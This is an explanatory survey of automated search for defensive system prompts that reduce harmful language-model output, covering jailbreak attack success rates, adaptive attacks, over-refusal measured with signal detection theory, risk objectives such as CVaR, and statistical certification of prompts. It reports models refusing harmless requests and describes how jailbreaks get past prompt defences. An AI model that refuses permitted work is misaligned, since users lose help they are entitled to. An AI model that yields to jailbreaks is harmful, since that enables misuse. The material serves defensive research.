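# Searching for prompts that minimise harmful output from language models

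## How prompts affect harmful output, and how harm is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything already in the model's input. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the text around it changes. Chatbot developers rely on this when they place a *system prompt* before the user's message. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the user doesn't control. It may set the assistant's manner, limit it to certain subjects, or tell it which requests to refuse.

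People usually write instructions against harmful output by hand and revise them when something goes wrong. An algorithm can also search for them by trying many candidate prompts, measuring how much harmful text the model produces under each, and keeping the best. Harmful text includes insults, hate speech, and competent help with fraud, malware or weapons.

The usual alternative to changing the prompt is fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Fine-tuning takes data and computing power, and sometimes it isn't an option. In *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the examples of fraud detection that needs hourly updates and medical applications where patient privacy rules out retraining. Developers who rent a model through an API often can't change its weights. In *Prompt Risk Control*,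 Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) present a method for choosing prompts that needs only the model's outputs, as long as nobody changes the model behind the API without notice.

A prompt is also quick to revise. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe eight rounds of work on the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, with about 48 hours of testing on real users in each round. They aimed to increase the share of users who came back the next day, and rejected any candidate prompt that did worse than before on offline safety tests.

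### Where the defensive text goes

A *defensive prompt* is any text or learned vector that a developer adds to the model's input to reduce harmful output. It can be the system prompt, a prefix just before the user's message, or a suffix just after it. The model reads the defensive prompt and the user's message as one sequence, so for security purposes they differ only in who can edit them. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, assume an attacker who can rewrite anything in the user's part of the input but can't change the system prompt or the special tokens that mark where each part begins.

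The most familiar defensive prompts are readable sentences. The search method SafeTune (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) selects from three of them, including "You are a helpful assistant that avoids harmful topics." People can review, argue about and correct such sentences.

A defensive prompt can also be a string of arbitrary tokens. Zhou and colleagues build their suffix by swapping one token at a time for a replacement that makes a safe reply more probable. The resulting string doesn't have to make sense to a human reader.

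A prompt can also contain no words. Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. A learned vector, or *soft prompt*, supplies these numbers directly. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the model's input becomes $[\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m; e_x]$, where $e_x$ is the embedding of the user's query $x$ and each $\theta_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers that an algorithm can adjust by tiny amounts. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes these vectors as "virtual tokens" that training adjusts while the model's own weights stay frozen. An API that accepts only text can't take them as input.

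### How a prompt optimiser works

A *prompt optimiser* is an algorithm that proposes prompts, scores them on examples, and keeps or revises the best. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps: generate starting candidates, evaluate each one, select the better ones and derive new candidates from them, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when scores level off. An early example, the Automatic Prompt Engineer from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), uses one language model to propose instructions and measures how well another model performs when following each one.

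Later optimisers make more use of failures. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small, typical example. The optimiser gets between 100 and 300 examples, half for training and half for validation. It runs the current prompt on the training half, collects the wrong answers, and sends them with the prompt to a second model, which analyses the failures and writes revised prompts. The optimiser keeps the revision with the highest accuracy on the validation half. After at most three rounds, the selected prompt is tested on a separate set of examples not used in the search. The same procedure would search for a safer prompt if it counted harmful answers instead of wrong ones. The separate test set matters because the search picks the highest-scoring prompt, and some of that score will be luck.

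Searching for better prompts is harder than tuning a numerical setting. If a thermostat works better at 20 degrees than at 19, it makes sense to try 21. Sentences have no such order. No wording lies halfway between "avoid" and "refuse", and an improvement from swapping one for the other doesn't indicate what to try next. One workaround is to represent prompts as points in an embedding space and search there, but the optimiser must still return to actual text. In an experiment in *GRAPE* (2026), the pool held 5,014 prompts. When the optimiser found a promising direction, it could only test the nearest prompt in the pool, which might be hardly any further in that direction.

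Each test also costs money, and its result varies slightly between runs because models usually pick their tokens with some randomness. SafeTune keeps 20 candidates in each of 15 generations and draws five responses per candidate, so a search on a single request takes roughly 1,500 responses.

Small edits to a prompt may also have large effects. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), on GPT-4-series models, treats refusal as a boundary near which a slight change of phrasing can turn a refusal into compliance, so a test with one wording may mislead. How far this generalises is less clear than the literature often assumes. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions under twelve templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28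 across templates under the usual automatic scoring, but only 0.005 when a language model judged whether the answers were correct.

Zhu and colleagues measured how quickly two prompts' scores stop being similar as the prompts diverge in meaning, and found that it depends on the task. On two benchmarks the similarity disappeared within a short distance, while on a third it lasted about four times as far. These results all concern accuracy. Refusal is closer to a yes-or-no decision, so it may well change more abruptly with small changes in wording, and a careful developer would test a safety prompt on several wordings of each request.

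### From a response to a score

An optimiser needs a number for every response. This number is the *loss*, with lower being better, and in Zollo and colleagues it usually lies between 0 and 1. (A summary of the losses over a whole population of queries, such as their average, is the *risk*.)

The easiest way to get a loss is to use a toxicity classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to rate how abusive a text is. It works reasonably well for insults but badly for a polite, well-organised guide to stealing passwords, which contains no abusive language. d'Aloisio and colleagues make the same point about recent research, noting that unsafe behaviour often takes the form of relevant, usable assistance and not only toxic language.

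For that kind of harm, researchers mostly use a *judge*, a model or classifier that classifies text as harmful or harmless. d'Aloisio and colleagues define a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful to the person asking. This excludes vile but off-topic rants and instructions too vague to follow. The loss of a candidate prompt is the share of its five responses that the judge classifies as harmful.

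People can also judge responses, but 1,500 per search is too many, so they more often check a sample of the automated judge's work. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) had one person label 105 responses by type (refusal, full compliance, a safe alternative and so on). The person's labels matched the automated ones for 72 responses. Most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives, which take more interpretation to label than outright refusals.

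A *jailbreak* rewords a harmful request, or adds text to it, to try to make the model answer. The standard measure for tests that attack a model this way is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attacked requests that get a response the judge classifies as harmful. If a tester uses jailbreaks on 100 requests and six get harmful responses, the ASR is 6%.

The measured rate of harm can depend substantially on whether testers count responses or requests. d'Aloisio and colleagues gave a very small model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, 137 harmful requests three times each, with no jailbreak added. The judge classed 46.7% of the responses as harmful, but 74.5% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The larger figure is the relevant one if an attacker can repeat a request. Two success rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of tries and used the same judge.

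### Refusing too much

A prompt that told the model to refuse everything would bring the ASR to zero, but it would also make the model useless. *Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The *benign pass rate* is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. In the test on 137 requests, Llama 3.2 1B gave only ten harmful responses, but it often gave a stock apology when a safe and useful reply to the person's problem was possible.

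So when a new system prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, there are two possible explanations. The model may now separate harmful from harmless requests better, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth tell these apart with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $FA$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, which is the over-refusal rate. Then

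$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A higher $d'$ means better separation. A lower $c$ means a greater readiness to refuse, whatever the request.

The study tested eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of explicitness, on 13 models using the same requests. The prompts mostly changed $c$. All 13 models were more ready to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing (average $c$ of 0.302) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.553). Spelling out the conditions for refusal, and then adding a default for doubtful cases, lowered $c$ further but left $d'$ about the same (2.36 for vague prompts, 2.35 for explicit ones and 2.41 with the default). The choice of model determined $d'$.

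For example, if a model's $d'$ is fixed at 2.37, moving $c$ from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, but also raises refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile may depend on the product, and a fall in the ASR alone doesn't show the increase in refusals of safe requests.

These results support only limited conclusions about prompt search. Cost restricted the tests of the three strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 28–30 requests each, so the evidence for the pattern comes mainly from smaller open models. The prompts were also written by hand, each with a single priority. An optimiser that scores candidates on harmful and harmless requests together might find wordings that do better. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gives some reason for hope. It tests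 requests that are harmful only once the model combines scattered pieces of information, and an instruction to consider the harm of the combination made all three models safer. The instruction's effect on 100 harmless but sensitive queries varied between models.

The benign pass rate also has a weakness, because a model can avoid refusing without answering the request. Gupta and Tanwisuth count anything short of an explicit refusal as a non-refusal, and about a third of all responses in their experiment were requests for clarification.

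### What the attacker knows

An ASR also depends on how much access the attacker had. An attacker with the least access sees only the model's replies, as any chatbot customer does, and can reword a request until something works. An attacker may instead have the model but not the defensive prompt, as when a developer builds a product on a model whose weights anyone can download. That attacker can prepare attacks on a private copy and hope that they still work once the hidden prompt is in place. The worst case for the developer is an attacker who has both the model and the prompt and can test attacks on the exact combination. If the prompt leaks, anyone who already had the model is in that position.

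An attack is *adaptive* if the attacker builds it with knowledge of the defence or adjusts it to the defence's responses. Even a customer who sees only the model's replies can therefore adapt, though more slowly. Zhou and colleagues include adaptive attacks in their search. They insert the current defensive suffix into the input before they generate the next attack, so the suffix must withstand attacks aimed at it. Attacks written before the defence existed are a much easier test.

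### What a prompt leaves in place

A prompt influences a model's output without changing its weights. If the weights hold enough information to explain how to make a weapon, that information is still there under the safest known system prompt, and a different input may elicit it.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that safety instructions have an especially shallow effect. They compared the activity in each layer of a model with and without a system prompt, and counted a layer as changed if the similarity fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, instructions to adopt a persona changed about half of the layers on average. Safety instructions changed 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a near-empty prompt. Telling the model that it had no restrictions produced almost the same layer-by-layer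 profile as the safety instructions.

They take this as an explanation of why jailbreaks keep working. The evidence is suggestive, but all 100 of their test queries were general ones about facts, reasoning and writing. None was dangerous, so an instruction to decline dangerous requests had little chance to change the output, and its effect on a harmful request could be much larger.

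## Stating the search as an optimisation problem

A prompt optimiser keeps the best prompt it finds, so the developer has to say what "best" means. Researchers mostly use five definitions, and these can disagree even about a very short list of prompts. As an invented example, suppose a developer has tested four system prompts for a chatbot and got these results:

| Prompt | Usefulness | Mean harm | CVaR of the worst 5% | Worst-attack ASR |
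|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.94 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Usefulness is an average quality score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Mean harm is the average loss. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average loss among the worst 5% of responses. Worst-attack ASR (attack success rate) is the success rate of the most effective jailbreak in a fixed test set.

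### Usefulness and mean harm

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts that the search can consider, $p$ one of those prompts, and $U(p)$ its usefulness. The simplest objective leaves harm out:

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; U(p).$$

This selects D, even though it has the worst figure in every other column. A developer might defend the objective by arguing that the model's training already makes it refuse dangerous requests, so the prompt only has to deal with quality. Zollo and colleagues, however, point out that people usually choose prompts by their average performance on a validation set, and warn that the prompt with the most helpful answers may also be unacceptably toxic for some users.

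An obvious repair is to subtract a penalty for harm. Let $L_p$ be the loss when the model answers a random query with prompt $p$ in place, and let $\mathbb{E}[L_p]$ be its average over all queries and responses. The objective becomes

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; U(p) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[L_p],$$

where the weight $\lambda \ge 0$ is the amount of usefulness that the developer would give up to remove one unit of mean harm. The attraction is practical, since any optimiser that can maximise one number can maximise this one. In the example, D scores $0.94 - 0.060\lambda$ and A scores $0.90 - 0.020\lambda$. The two are equal at $\lambda = 1$. Below that weight D wins, and above it A wins. B and C don't win at any weight, because A is more useful than either and also has lower mean harm.

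B ranks below A on mean harm because its ordinary responses have a higher average loss. A prompt's mean harm is 0.05 times the average loss in its worst 5% of responses, plus 0.95 times the average loss in the rest. For A, the first part is $0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.020$, which is the whole mean, so the other 95% of its responses must be harmless. A would have these figures if 2% of its responses were as harmful as possible and the rest had a loss of zero. B's worst 5% contribute only 0.0075, but its other responses have an average loss of about 0.018, perhaps because they are slightly rude. Mean harm can therefore rank a prompt that often produces slightly rude responses below one that occasionally produces dangerous help.

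Minimising the mean loss would minimise the total damage if a response with a loss of 1 did fifty times as much damage as one with a loss of 0.02. But there is little reason to think that toxicity scores, or a judge's marks out of ten, are proportional to damage.

### The worst 5%

To deal with rare, severe responses directly, a developer can measure the upper tail of the losses. One way is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a stated share $\beta$ of responses does not exceed:

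$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(L_p) = \inf\{\, t : \Pr(L_p \le t) \ge \beta \,\}.$$

With $\beta = 0.95$, this is the smallest number $t$ such that at least 95% of responses have a loss of $t$ or less. Requirements in this form are easy to state. Zollo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that wants at least 92.5% of its chatbot's responses to have a toxicity score below 0.05.

The weakness of VaR is that it takes no account of how bad things get past the threshold. A's VaR at 95% is zero, because 95% of its responses are harmless, and the other three prompts all have a positive VaR. Minimising VaR would therefore select A, whose worst responses are far more harmful than B's. CVaR fixes this by averaging over the tail:

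$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L_p) = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 \mathrm{VaR}_t(L_p)\, dt \;=\; \min_{\eta}\Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, L_p - \eta)\big] \Big\}.$$

The first expression averages the VaR over every level from $\beta$ to 1. The second gives the same number by a different route: it takes a trial threshold $\eta$, adds $1/(1-\beta)$ times the average excess above it (20 times, for the worst 5%), and looks for the threshold that makes the total smallest. The VaR is one such threshold. This form is convenient for an optimiser because it contains only an ordinary average. The third objective is then

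$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L_p),$$

and it selects B, at 0.15.

Averaging harm over the worst 5% of responses gives weight to dangerous cases without making the score depend on the single worst response. *RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, makes this argument for averaging over the worst share. It scores a robot's possible commands on a limited number of simulated futures, so under a strict worst-case rule one freak simulation would determine a command's score. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) makes the same case for a search over programs that a language model writes, and adds that a fixed percentile ignores how severe the outcomes beyond it are. The argument against relying on the single worst case seems at least as strong for prompts, where the worst "harmful" response in a batch may just be a mistake by the judge. CVaR is still harder to estimate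 than a mean, because a test with 200 responses has only ten in the worst 5%.

CVaR also needs a graded loss. If a judge only answers yes or no, many responses tie, and *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) warns that describing CVaR as the average beyond the threshold is then ambiguous. The formulas above still work but add little. When a share $r$ of responses is harmful and every harmful response has a loss of 1, the CVaR of the worst 5% is $r/0.05$, up to a maximum of 1. It ranks prompts as the mean does until 5% of responses are harmful, and beyond that point it can't separate them. A developer with a yes-or-no judge could get a graded loss by scoring several responses at once, as SafeTune does.

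### Limits instead of weights

A search that only minimises harm could end in blanket refusal, so the fourth objective brings usefulness back and treats harm as a condition that a prompt must meet:

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; U(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(p) \le \alpha.$$

$R(p)$ is the risk the developer wants to limit, and $\alpha$ is its highest acceptable value. With a limit of 0.20 on the CVaR, B and C qualify, and the search selects B because it is more useful. With a limit of 0.03 on mean harm, A, B and C all qualify, and the search selects A. The choice of prompt therefore depends heavily on which risk is limited. The developers of the chatbot Ash used their safety tests as a limit of this kind.

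The main argument for a limit is that some harm shouldn't be traded for helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that methods which make this trade-off can produce unacceptable responses in sensitive domains. A limit is also easier to discuss, because people can argue about whether 5% is too many unsafe answers, while hardly anyone has an opinion about whether $\lambda$ should be 3 or 4.

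A limit and a weight are closely related, and optimisers often enforce the first by adjusting the second. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, search for system prompts under several limits at once. Each cost $C_i(p)$, such as the rate of over-refusal, has a limit $\alpha_i$ and a weight $\lambda_i$. Their optimiser ranks prompts by

$$U(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big( C_i(p) - \alpha_i \big).$$

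After each round, it raises $\lambda_i$ if the leading prompts exceed limit $i$ on average, and lowers it if they fall below that limit. A language model then rewrites some of the prompts, using instructions that include the current weights and examples of failures.

In one test, on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 as customer-service agents in three domains, CAPO found a prompt within every limit in all six combinations of model and domain. Two optimisers that used fixed, equal weights each did so in only one combination. A third, which ranked prompts by the Pareto frontier (the set of prompts where any gain on one objective means a loss on another), did so in none. A prompt can be on the frontier and still break a limit. D, for example, is on it simply because it is the most useful.

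In another test, closer to the subject of harmful output, the search had to maximise accuracy on school maths problems while keeping unsafe answers to harmful requests at or below 5% and over-refusal at or below 12%, along with two limits on length and formatting. The starting prompt had 0.8% unsafe answers and 17.2% over-refusal. One variant of CAPO reduced over-refusal to 10.2%, but unsafe answers rose to 3.1% and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.2%. The rise in unsafe answers is consistent with the objective, which doesn't reward a prompt for being safer than the limit. None of the comparison optimisers met the over-refusal limit. The differences are small in absolute terms (the percentages fit a sample of 128 requests, so 3.1% would be four unsafe answers), and Dong and colleagues say that a prompt which meets a limit in their evaluation may not meet it over the whole population of queries.

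There may also be no weight that selects the most useful prompt within a limit. Suppose the developer sets a generous limit of 0.45 on the CVaR. A, B and C qualify, and A is the most useful of them. But if the developer maximises usefulness minus a weight times the CVaR, no weight selects A, because D scores highest for weights below about 0.18 and B scores highest for weights above it. Dong and colleagues' analysis rules this out by assuming strong duality, a condition under which the best weighted score and the best constrained score agree. A finite list of prompts needn't satisfy it, so a developer with such a list should check the limit directly.

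### The worst attack

The objectives so far deal with queries as they normally arrive. An attacker, however, chooses the query. The fifth objective therefore judges each prompt by the attack that works best against it:

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathrm{ASR}(p, a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of attacks and $\mathrm{ASR}(p,a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ when prompt $p$ is in place. It selects C, at 0.05, although C is the least useful of the four and has higher mean harm than A or B. The figures can diverge like this because jailbreaks may be so rare among ordinary queries that they barely affect the mean.

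Zhou and colleagues use a version of this objective to search for their defensive suffix, reasoning that an attacker can switch between jailbreaks until one works. An attacker who does this for each request can succeed more often than the worst-attack ASR indicates. If one jailbreak succeeds on 30 requests out of 100 and another succeeds on a different 30, the worst-attack ASR is 30%, but an attacker who tries both gets harmful answers to 60. A developer worried about persistent attackers should take the maximum over jailbreaks separately for each request and then average.

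The idea comes from adversarial training, which researchers developed mainly for image classifiers. Small changes to an image, sometimes invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. An inner step searches for the change that causes the most error, and an outer step adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the error on the changed image. Zhou and colleagues, citing 2018 work by Madry and others, describe adversarial training as the most successful defence in practice. Their own outer step changes the prompt instead of the weights. CVaR comes from finance, where analysts used it to describe extreme losses. Zollo and colleagues credit it to a 2000 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev.

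### What each objective assumes

Usefulness, mean harm and CVaR are all defined over a population of queries, so a developer estimates them by testing each prompt on a sample and hopes that future users will ask similar things. Zollo and colleagues' basic guarantees require the sample queries to be drawn independently from the same population that the deployed model will face. Testing a chatbot on homework questions and then releasing it to the general public would break this assumption, and so would a news event that suddenly changed what people ask about.

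CVaR is somewhat more robust here than the mean. It equals the highest mean loss that could result from changing how common each case is, as long as no case becomes more than $1/(1-\beta)$ times as common as before. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes training on the CVaR over users' queries in these terms, as if an adversary had reweighted them. For the worst 5%, the factor is 20, so B's CVaR of 0.15 means that its mean harm would stay at or below 0.15 even if the queries it handles worst became up to 20 times as frequent. The same change could raise A's mean harm to 0.40. But reweighting can't introduce a query that had no chance of appearing before, so this bound usually doesn't cover new jailbreaks.

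The worst-attack objective depends on which attacks are listed, but not on how often each one occurs. Zhou and colleagues define $\mathcal{A}$ as every change to the user's text that fits within the maximum input length, which is more than any search can try. In practice, the search takes the maximum over the few attacks that somebody has implemented. Prompt Adversarial Tuning, a similar method from the same period, optimised against only one. C's 0.05 is therefore a measurement on known attacks, and is much weaker evidence about new jailbreaks. It also assumes a small, fixed set of harmful requests.

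Since the assumptions fail in different circumstances, it makes sense to use more than one objective. A developer could maximise usefulness while requiring a CVaR of at most 0.20 and a worst-attack ASR of at most 0.10, which would select C. Raising the ASR limit to 0.30 would select B instead, which would increase usefulness by 0.08 but make the model six times as easy to jailbreak.

### The same objectives in fine-tuning

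Researchers have tested tail objectives more thoroughly in fine-tuning than in prompt search. Much of this work builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model learns from people's preferences between pairs of responses. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a separate model of harm and a limit on the average harm. The limit applies to the average largely for convenience. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that keeping every possible response within the limit is hard with a neural network.

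Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, object that very good responses can then offset very bad ones. Their method, RA-RLHF, generates a batch of responses and updates the model only on the lowest-scoring ones. It starts with the full batch and shrinks the selection gradually, because a model trained only on its failures has no examples of success to learn from.

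They tested it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with the task of finishing movie reviews positively. On reviews with the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after RA-RLHF. The text became slightly less fluent by the usual measure. RA-RLHF also performed best on two toxicity datasets. Adding the instruction "generate positive sentiment" to the original model's input had almost no effect (−2.60), but GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions, so this is weak evidence about current models.

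Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, found a trade-off like the one between prompts A and B in trained models. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with different weightings of the harm distribution, and compared them with Safe RLHF. The version weighted towards CVaR produced less harm in the tail but more on average. It also gave more safe responses, 97% against 93%, although a reward model rated it less helpful. The same model of harm was used to guide the training and score these results, so they may overstate the method's benefit. When GPT-4o-mini compared the two models on a separate set of harmful requests, it preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and called the rest ties, which is not a clear difference given the variation between training runs.

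Both methods fix the size of the tail before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes the risk level as an input, so that a medical service could set it to focus on the worst 10% of responses and a creative-writing app on the worst 90%. A small extra network turns the chosen level into adjustments to some of the model's weights. They trained on five levels and tested on four others in between. On a harm benchmark where higher scores are safer, the adjustable model scored 8.54 for its worst 20% of responses, compared with 8.58 for a separate model trained for that level. The untrained model scored 0.98 when given the risk level in its prompt.

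That last figure is weak evidence against prompting, because the main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters and one fixed form of instruction, without searching for a better one. The benefit of being able to adjust the level is also less clear, because one strict model would have done nearly as well throughout. On the same benchmark, a model trained only on its worst 10% scored 8.48 for the worst 20% and 9.14 for the worst 80%, where the adjustable model scored 9.19.

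Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved how to choose the level. They found no generally accepted procedure in any field that uses CVaR. People mostly follow regulations, or try several values and see how much the answer changes. A developer who searches for prompts can try several values with fairly little computation, because they can calculate the CVaR at every level from the same scored responses.

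## Statistical guarantees for choosing from a fixed list of prompts

Every objective in the last section depends on a prompt's true risk, but a developer can only estimate that risk from a sample of queries. The estimate is too low about as often as it is too high for a prompt picked in advance, but it is usually too low for the best-scoring prompt on a list, because a prompt can score best partly by chance.

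With a long list, luck becomes very likely. Suppose a developer has 100 prompts that each truly fail on 5% of attacks, and tests each one on its own 100 attacks. The number of failures $X$ for one prompt follows a binomial distribution, so the chance that the prompt shows a failure rate of 1% or less is

$$\Pr(X \le 1) = 0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.0059 + 0.0312 = 0.0371.$$

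The chance that none of the 100 prompts has a measured failure rate of 1% or less is $(1-0.0371)^{100} \approx 0.023$. The best prompt therefore measures 1% or less about 98% of the time, and there is a 45% chance that at least one prompt has no observed failures. The developer would then announce a failure rate of 1% or less for a prompt whose true rate is at least five times as high.

Developers more often test every prompt on the same attacks. This weakens the effect, because an easy set of attacks improves all the scores together. If all 100 prompts failed on exactly the same attacks, their scores would be identical and the chance would be 3.7%.

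Real searches show the same bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. They compared the score that guided the search with accuracy on 600 separate questions. The final prompt's score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the search used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. These figures come from many rounds of selection on the same questions. When the search chose just once among four rewrites, using 16 questions, the winner's true lead over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

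The usual remedy is to score the winner again on fresh examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that prompt selection needs this even though the model learns nothing from the examples, because choosing the prompt biases the score. Hu and Tang found that using 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the measured improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

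A developer with a safety limit also needs to know how wrong the estimate could be. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) therefore recommend first setting the highest acceptable risk, then using the data to find settings that can be shown to stay within it.

### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo and colleagues apply this idea to prompts. Their method, Prompt Risk Control, works as follows:

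1. The developer fixes a list of candidate prompts $P$, a loss, and a risk $R$ such as the mean or the VaR. The developer also sets the limit $\alpha$ and an error probability $\delta$.
2. The model answers every query in a *calibration set* (examples kept apart from the writing of the prompts) under each prompt, and a scorer gives each response a loss.
3. For each prompt, a statistical formula turns these losses into an upper bound $\hat R(p)$, which the true risk is unlikely to exceed.
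4. The developer keeps the prompts with $\hat R(p) < \alpha$. These form the set $\hat P$.
5. The developer deploys the most useful prompt in $\hat P$.

The set $\hat P$ is an *$(\alpha, \delta)$-risk-controlling prompt set* if

$$\Pr\big(R(p) \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } p \in \hat P\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over random draws of the calibration set, since an unlucky sample of queries can make an unsafe prompt look safe. With $\delta = 0.05$, the set of accepted prompts would include any prompt over the limit in at most one draw in 20. This does not mean that 95% of responses are safe.

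Because the guarantee covers the whole set at once, the developer can reuse the calibration queries in the last step to compare the prompts' usefulness. Whichever prompt the developer picks, its risk is within the limit unless the calibration draw was one for which the guarantee fails. The chosen prompt's measured usefulness is still inflated by luck, so the developer should measure it again on fresh queries.

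The set can also be empty. Zollo and colleagues suggest that an organisation may then need to improve the model before releasing it. In two tests on summarising news articles, their model's losses were around 0.80 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bounds were too close to 1 to be informative. An empty set doesn't prove that every prompt is unsafe, because a safe prompt can fail to qualify when there is too little calibration data.

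### Bounding the mean loss

For the mean, Zollo and colleagues use a procedure from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) that treats the selection as a series of hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis for prompt $p_j$ is that its risk exceeds the limit, $H_j: R(p_j) > \alpha$. The p-value is an upper bound on the chance of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true, and the procedure certifies the prompt if its p-value is small enough.

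When the loss is a yes or no, the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. If the limit is a 5% failure rate and a prompt fails on none of 100 attacks, the p-value is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.0059$, the probability that a prompt with a failure rate of exactly 5% would do as well. For a single prompt chosen in advance, this is well below a significance threshold of 0.05.

For a list of $N$ prompts, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which requires each p-value to be at most $\delta/N$. If every prompt on the list broke the limit, the chance that any particular one passed would be at most $\delta/N$, so the chance that at least one passed would be at most $N \times \delta/N = \delta$. This holds however the results are related, so all the prompts can be tested on the same queries. With 100 prompts the threshold is 0.0005, and a prompt with no failures would need at least 149 attacks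 to pass, compared with 59 if it were the only prompt on the list.

A list 100 times as long thus needs only two and a half times as many attacks per prompt. The same pattern appears with graded losses between 0 and 1, where Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

$$\hat R(p) = \bar L_p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\bar L_p$ is the mean loss on $n$ calibration queries. With 3,500 queries and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.021 for one prompt, 0.029 for 20 and 0.033 for 100.

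Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when losses are low, because it allows for far more variation than a loss with a mean near zero can have. Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly use a sharper version, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. For a measured mean $\bar L_p$ below $\alpha$, it is

$$\min\Big(e^{-n\,h(\bar L_p,\,\alpha)},\;\; e \cdot \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n \bar L_p \rceil\big)\Big),$$

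where $h(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ and $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of failures in $n$ attempts at a failure rate of $\alpha$. Suppose a prompt has a mean loss of 0.02 on 500 queries and the limit is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of 0.41. The sharper version gives about 0.001, which is low enough to certify the prompt on a list of 20. Zollo and colleagues also found the sharper version tighter in practice, when they bounded the error rate of a code-writing model on 500 problems in each of 100 trials.

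A developer can sometimes avoid Bonferroni's correction by using *fixed-sequence testing*. The developer orders the prompts before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. This procedure accepts a bad prompt only if the first bad prompt in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this method much more powerful than Bonferroni's correction for numerical thresholds, which have a natural order. Prompts have no natural order, so a developer would have to use separate data to find a good one.

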